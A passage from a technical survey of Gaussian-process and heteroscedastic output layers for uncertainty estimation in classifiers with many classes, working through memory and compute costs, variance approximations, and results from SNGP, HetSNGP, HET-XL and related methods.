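| 50,257 | 10,600 TB | 211 GB | 10 GB | 4.2 MB |

The Kronecker version stores one C × C matrix for how the classes interact and one R × R matrix for the features, and approximates every block by a product of the two. It keeps the correlations between classes but assumes the network confuses the same classes everywhere in the embedding space. According to *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, when there are many classes, Laplace methods need Kronecker or diagonal approximations, which hurt performance.

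At 10 trillion operations per second, factoring the full matrix for 1,000 classes would take about 10 hours, while factoring 1,000 separate matrices would take a fraction of a second. Separate matrices slow down prediction, because each image needs CR² multiplications. For ImageNet that is about a billion, compared with roughly 4 billion for a ResNet-50.

Liu and colleagues trained on processors with 8 GiB of memory per core, so a separate matrix for each ImageNet class would have filled about half of one core's memory. The matrices would fit easily on a current GPU with 80 GB.

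### One variance for all classes

For CIFAR-100, CLINC and ImageNet, Liu and colleagues use a single shared matrix:

P = I + Σ p\*(1 − p\*) φφᵀ

Here p\* is the largest class probability for each training example. They describe the resulting covariance as an upper bound on the covariances of the separate classes. The algebra shows the opposite. For any other class k,

p\*(1 − p\*) − p_k(1 − p_k) = (p\* − p_k)(1 − p\* − p_k)

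Neither factor on the right can be negative, because p\* is the largest probability and no two probabilities add up to more than 1. The shared precision is therefore at least as large as that of any class, so the shared variance is a lower bound on each class's variance.

The paper also calls the shared matrix a maximum-entropy choice. This is true of the yes-or-no question "is it class k?", whose answer is most uncertain for the top class, but not of the Gaussian over the weights, whose entropy falls as its covariance shrinks.

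The gap between a class's own variance and the shared variance can be large. Suppose 1,000 examples share a feature direction, and the model assigns probability 0.9 to the correct class and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 999 classes. Each of those 999 classes has a probability of about 0.0001, so the examples barely constrain its weights. The class's own variance in that direction is 0.91, but the shared matrix gives 0.011. If the logits vary independently with their own variances, averaging the softmax lowers the top probability from 0.90 to about 0.85, whereas with the shared variance it stays at 0.90.

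Tuning the kernel amplitude on held-out data can correct the average size of this error, but one number can't correct it separately for each class. The error is largest for rare classes that resemble common ones. For example, a rare dog breed might have 5 training photographs with nearly the same features as 1,000 photographs of a common breed. If the model gives the rare breed a probability of 0.005 on the common photographs and 0.5 on its own, the variance for the rare breed should be about 0.14. The shared matrix gives 0.011, as if the model had learned the rare breed from all 1,005 photographs. A rare class with features of its own avoids this problem, because only its own examples add precision in the direction of those features.

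A single variance also can't show which classes the model might be confusing. If all logits vary independently with variance v, the difference between any two has variance 2v. This variance is the same for husky versus malamute as for husky versus truck, so only the mean logits can show that the first pair is easier to confuse.

### More classes may need more random features

A simplified calculation suggests that R can't stay at 1,024, so the shared matrix would grow beyond 4.2 MB. Suppose the network gathers each class into a tight cluster, and the clusters are so far apart that their feature vectors point in unrelated directions. Suppose also that each class has 1,280 training examples, about as many as an ImageNet class, and that p\* = 0.9. Each cluster then adds w = 115 to the precision in its own direction.

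For an input far from every cluster, the average variance v is approximately the solution of

v = 1 / (1 + (C/R) × w / (1 + wv))

A familiar input has variance v/(1 + wv). With 1,024 random features this gives:

| Classes | Variance, familiar input | Variance, unfamiliar input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0086 | 0.99 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.0086 | 0.90 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.10 | 13 |
| 21,800 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 1.05 |

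With 1,000 classes, the training data cover almost all of the 1,024 directions, leaving few that can mark an input as unfamiliar. With 21,800 classes, the variance no longer separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Raising R to 8,192 would bring the ratio for 1,000 classes back to about 100, but the shared matrix would take 268 MB. Keeping the same number of features per class on ImageNet-21k would require about 179,000 features and a 128 GB matrix.

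The effect is probably weaker with real embeddings, because networks tend to place related classes near each other, so 1,000 classes may occupy far fewer than 1,000 directions. Liu and colleagues also found that performance was not very sensitive to R between 512 and 2,048. But their ImageNet test measured accuracy and calibration only on clean and corrupted images, not on unseen classes, where the effect should be strongest. Measuring the variance on unseen classes at several values of R would be a simple check.

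### Inducing points for every class

A variational GP classifier for C classes has C functions, each with its own M × M covariance over the M inducing points. With M = 512 and 1,000 classes, these covariances take 1.05 GB. Training with Adam roughly quadruples this, because it also stores a gradient and two running averages for each entry. If each class has its own kernel, every step must also factor C kernel matrices, which takes time proportional to CM³.

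Each GP needs more inducing points (M) as the number of classes (C) grows. If the GP for "husky" had inducing points only near huskies, its variance would stay at the full prior value for every photograph of a truck, however many trucks the training set contained. Each GP therefore needs points near examples of every class. DUE used 10 points for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, and one point per class is a reasonable minimum. With M = C, the covariances contain C³ numbers, which take 4 GB for 1,000 classes and about 42 TB for ImageNet-21k.

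There are several ways to reduce this:

- **Sharing the kernel and inducing points.** The computer then factors one kernel matrix per step instead of C, although each class keeps its own M × M covariance. Galy-Fajou and colleagues compared shared and separate kernel settings on a dataset of 58,000 examples. Separate settings took longer and did not significantly improve predictions. In the same test, 200 inducing points were nearly as good as 400.
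- **Mixing a few GPs.** J functions can produce C logits through a C × J matrix of weights. Fifty GPs with 512 points each need 52 MB for their covariances, whatever the number of classes.
- **Using a diagonal covariance.** This stores CM variances instead of CM² numbers. SIKA-GP does this for the weights of its grid functions. With 512 features, 129 grid points and separate weights for each class, it would need about 0.5 GB for 1,000 classes and 11.5 GB for ImageNet-21k.

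Mixing also creates correlations between classes, which the other two methods do not. If a_cj is the weight of GP j in the logit of class c, and v_j is that GP's variance, the difference between the logits of classes c and k has variance

Σ (a_cj − a_kj)² v_j

The outputs for two dog breeds with similar weights rise and fall together, as they should. But if the weights are identical, the model has no uncertainty about which of the two breeds an image shows, even far from the data. A small J makes this missing uncertainty more likely, because J functions can vary in only J independent ways.

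Wilson and colleagues didn't use this saving in their SV-DKL experiments, which had as many GPs as classes. The mixing matrix started as the identity, but training on handwritten digits led to some sharing, with the logit for 9 depending heavily on the GPs for 0 and 6.

Galy-Fajou and colleagues recommend training on random subsets of the classes when there are very many. This doesn't reduce the computation at prediction time, because each prediction still needs the function values of all C classes. Their largest benchmarks have only 10 classes.

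### Sampling thousands of logits

Most of these models then average the softmax by Monte Carlo sampling. Mucsányi and colleagues report that for C classes with correlated logits, the time to draw S samples scales as SC + C³ and the memory as SC + C², because the computer has to factor a C × C covariance matrix for each input.

For 1,000 classes, the factorisation takes about 0.3 billion multiplications per image, less than a tenth of what a ResNet-50 uses. For ImageNet-21k, it takes 3.5 trillion, nearly 900 times as many as the network, and the covariance for a single image occupies 1.9 GB. Sampling from a full covariance of that size is impractical for routine use.

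A low-rank covariance avoids the factorisation. With J mixed GPs and C classes, each sample of the logits requires drawing J random numbers and multiplying them by the mixing matrix, so S samples take about SJC multiplications. For 100 samples, 50 GPs and 21,800 classes, this is about 100 million. Sampling is even easier with SNGP's shared variance, because the logits are independent.

Computing the closed-form probabilities of Mucsányi and colleagues takes time proportional to the number of classes, C. The formulas ignore correlations between classes, so a model does not need to compute them. For example, a heteroscedastic classifier can drop the low-rank part of its logit covariance and keep the diagonal.

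### Were variational GPs prohibitive on ImageNet?

In 2022, Liu and colleagues wrote that rival methods built on spectrally normalised networks were "computationally prohibitive" for tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet. The methods they named were variational GPs, Gaussian mixtures and stochastic differential equations.

Later work contradicts this for Gaussian mixtures. DDU's covariance matrices for 1,000 classes take about 17 GB with the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, but the 2024 benchmark of uncertainty methods still ran DDU on ImageNet.

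For variational GPs, the claim seems to have depended on the hardware and on the number of inducing points, M. With a minibatch of 128, 512 shared inducing points and 1,000 classes, the variances take about 34 billion multiplications per step, while computing the embeddings with a ResNet-50 takes about 500 billion. Memory is the tighter limit. With 1,000 inducing points, the covariances and the optimiser's copies take about 16 GB. That is twice what one core of the 2022 hardware could hold, but well within the capacity of a current GPU.

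It is less certain that such a layer would train well. The inducing-point layer that Zhao, Chen and colleagues attached to a ResNet-34 in 2025 failed with just 100 classes. The variational layers of Zhao, Tuo and Tian worked on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and the 150 of CLINC, and SV-DKL's ImageNet test covered 20 categories. In these tests, variational GPs worked with considerably fewer classes than their computational requirements would allow. The 2022 claim therefore seems to overstate the computational burden, but SNGP still has much better evidence at 1,000 classes.

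### Combining GP variance with label noise

Datasets with many classes usually have noisier labels, because more of the classes resemble each other and one photograph may fit several. GP variance does not measure this label noise, which is a form of aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) introduces Heteroscedastic SNGP (HetSNGP), which adds a learned label-noise covariance to SNGP's distance-based variance.

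On ImageNet, HetSNGP had better accuracy and likelihood than SNGP and came close to a heteroscedastic classifier without a GP. The paper attributes the remaining gap to spectral normalization and a more restricted output layer. Of the methods tested, HetSNGP had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images, and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify.

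Both the GP and the label-noise model were useful at 1,000 classes. The GP contributed most on test images that differed from the training data, and the label-noise model on those that did not. A user who expects only familiar images would do slightly better without the GP.

*Plex* (2022) tests GP layers on much larger networks. It takes pretrained image and text models and adds BatchEnsemble, which creates an ensemble by making small changes to shared weights. It also replaces the last layer with either a GP or a heteroscedastic layer. The text models, based on T5, have about 77 million, 250 million and 880 million parameters.

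The size of the network has little effect on the GP layer. The smallest T5 model has embeddings of 512 numbers and the largest 1,024, so an elevenfold increase in parameters only doubles the input to the GP. *Plex* is therefore evidence that GP layers work with large pretrained networks, which is a separate question from whether they work with many classes. *Plex* also uses an ensemble, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the GP.

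### Beyond 1,000 classes

The next table lists the largest class counts among the methods discussed, with the accuracy or resources reported for each. The accuracies are not comparable across rows because the networks and amounts of training data differ.

| Method | Year | Source of the variance | Classes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKA-GP | 2026 | Variational GP | 150 | About 95% accuracy, 3.4 minutes per epoch |
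| HetSNGP | 2021 | Random-feature GP and label noise | 1,000 | More accurate than SNGP |
| SNGP | 2022 | Random-feature GP | 1,000 | 76.1% accuracy |
| GP layer with normCDF | 2025 | Random-feature GP | 1,000 | 80.7% accuracy |
| Last-layer sampling | 2026 | GP with a linear kernel | 1,000 | 10.7 hours, 15 GB |
| GP-Adapter | 2026 | Small exact GPs for each class | 1,000 | 70.3% accuracy |
| Diagonal heteroscedastic classifier | 2020 | Label noise only | 21,843 | 0.9% better than a plain network |
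| HET-XL | 2023 | Label noise only | 30,000 | Up to 4 billion images |

The two models with the most classes don't use a GP. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) trained a ResNet-152 on 12.8 million images from ImageNet-21k. The network predicts a separate noise variance for each class, so the covariance is diagonal. An image in this dataset can have several labels, and the model applies a sigmoid to each logit instead of a softmax to all of them.

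*Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021) then tested whether modelling correlations between classes helps at this scale. On ImageNet-21k, the diagonal model, which ignores these correlations, had an average precision of 46.8 per cent. Modelling the full covariance improved this only slightly, but it helped more on JFT, another very large image collection. This is mildly encouraging for GP layers that ignore correlations, but the experiments concern label noise, and uncertainty from lack of data may behave differently.

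In the earlier heteroscedastic models, the number of extra parameters grows in proportion to the number of classes. *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2023) introduced HET-XL, a method that removes this dependence. HET-XL needed 14 times fewer extra parameters than the standard version and performed consistently better on datasets with up to 30,000 classes. Collier and colleagues also used it to train a model that matches images with text, which they describe as a classification problem with 3.5 billion classes.

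HET-XL shows that a Gaussian over the logits can be used even with very large class counts. However, its variance has a different meaning from a GP's, because the network learns it from the training labels and it need not grow as an input moves away from the data.

Language models would be a natural next test because choosing the next token is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. Mucsányi and colleagues name language modelling as a field where the computation needed for sampling limits Gaussian methods. The last-layer sampler in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* stores sampled weights instead of a covariance matrix, so its memory grows only in proportion to the number of classes. For GPT-2's full vocabulary, ten samples of the output weights would take about 1.5 GB. The paper's GPT-2 experiment classified film reviews into only two classes.
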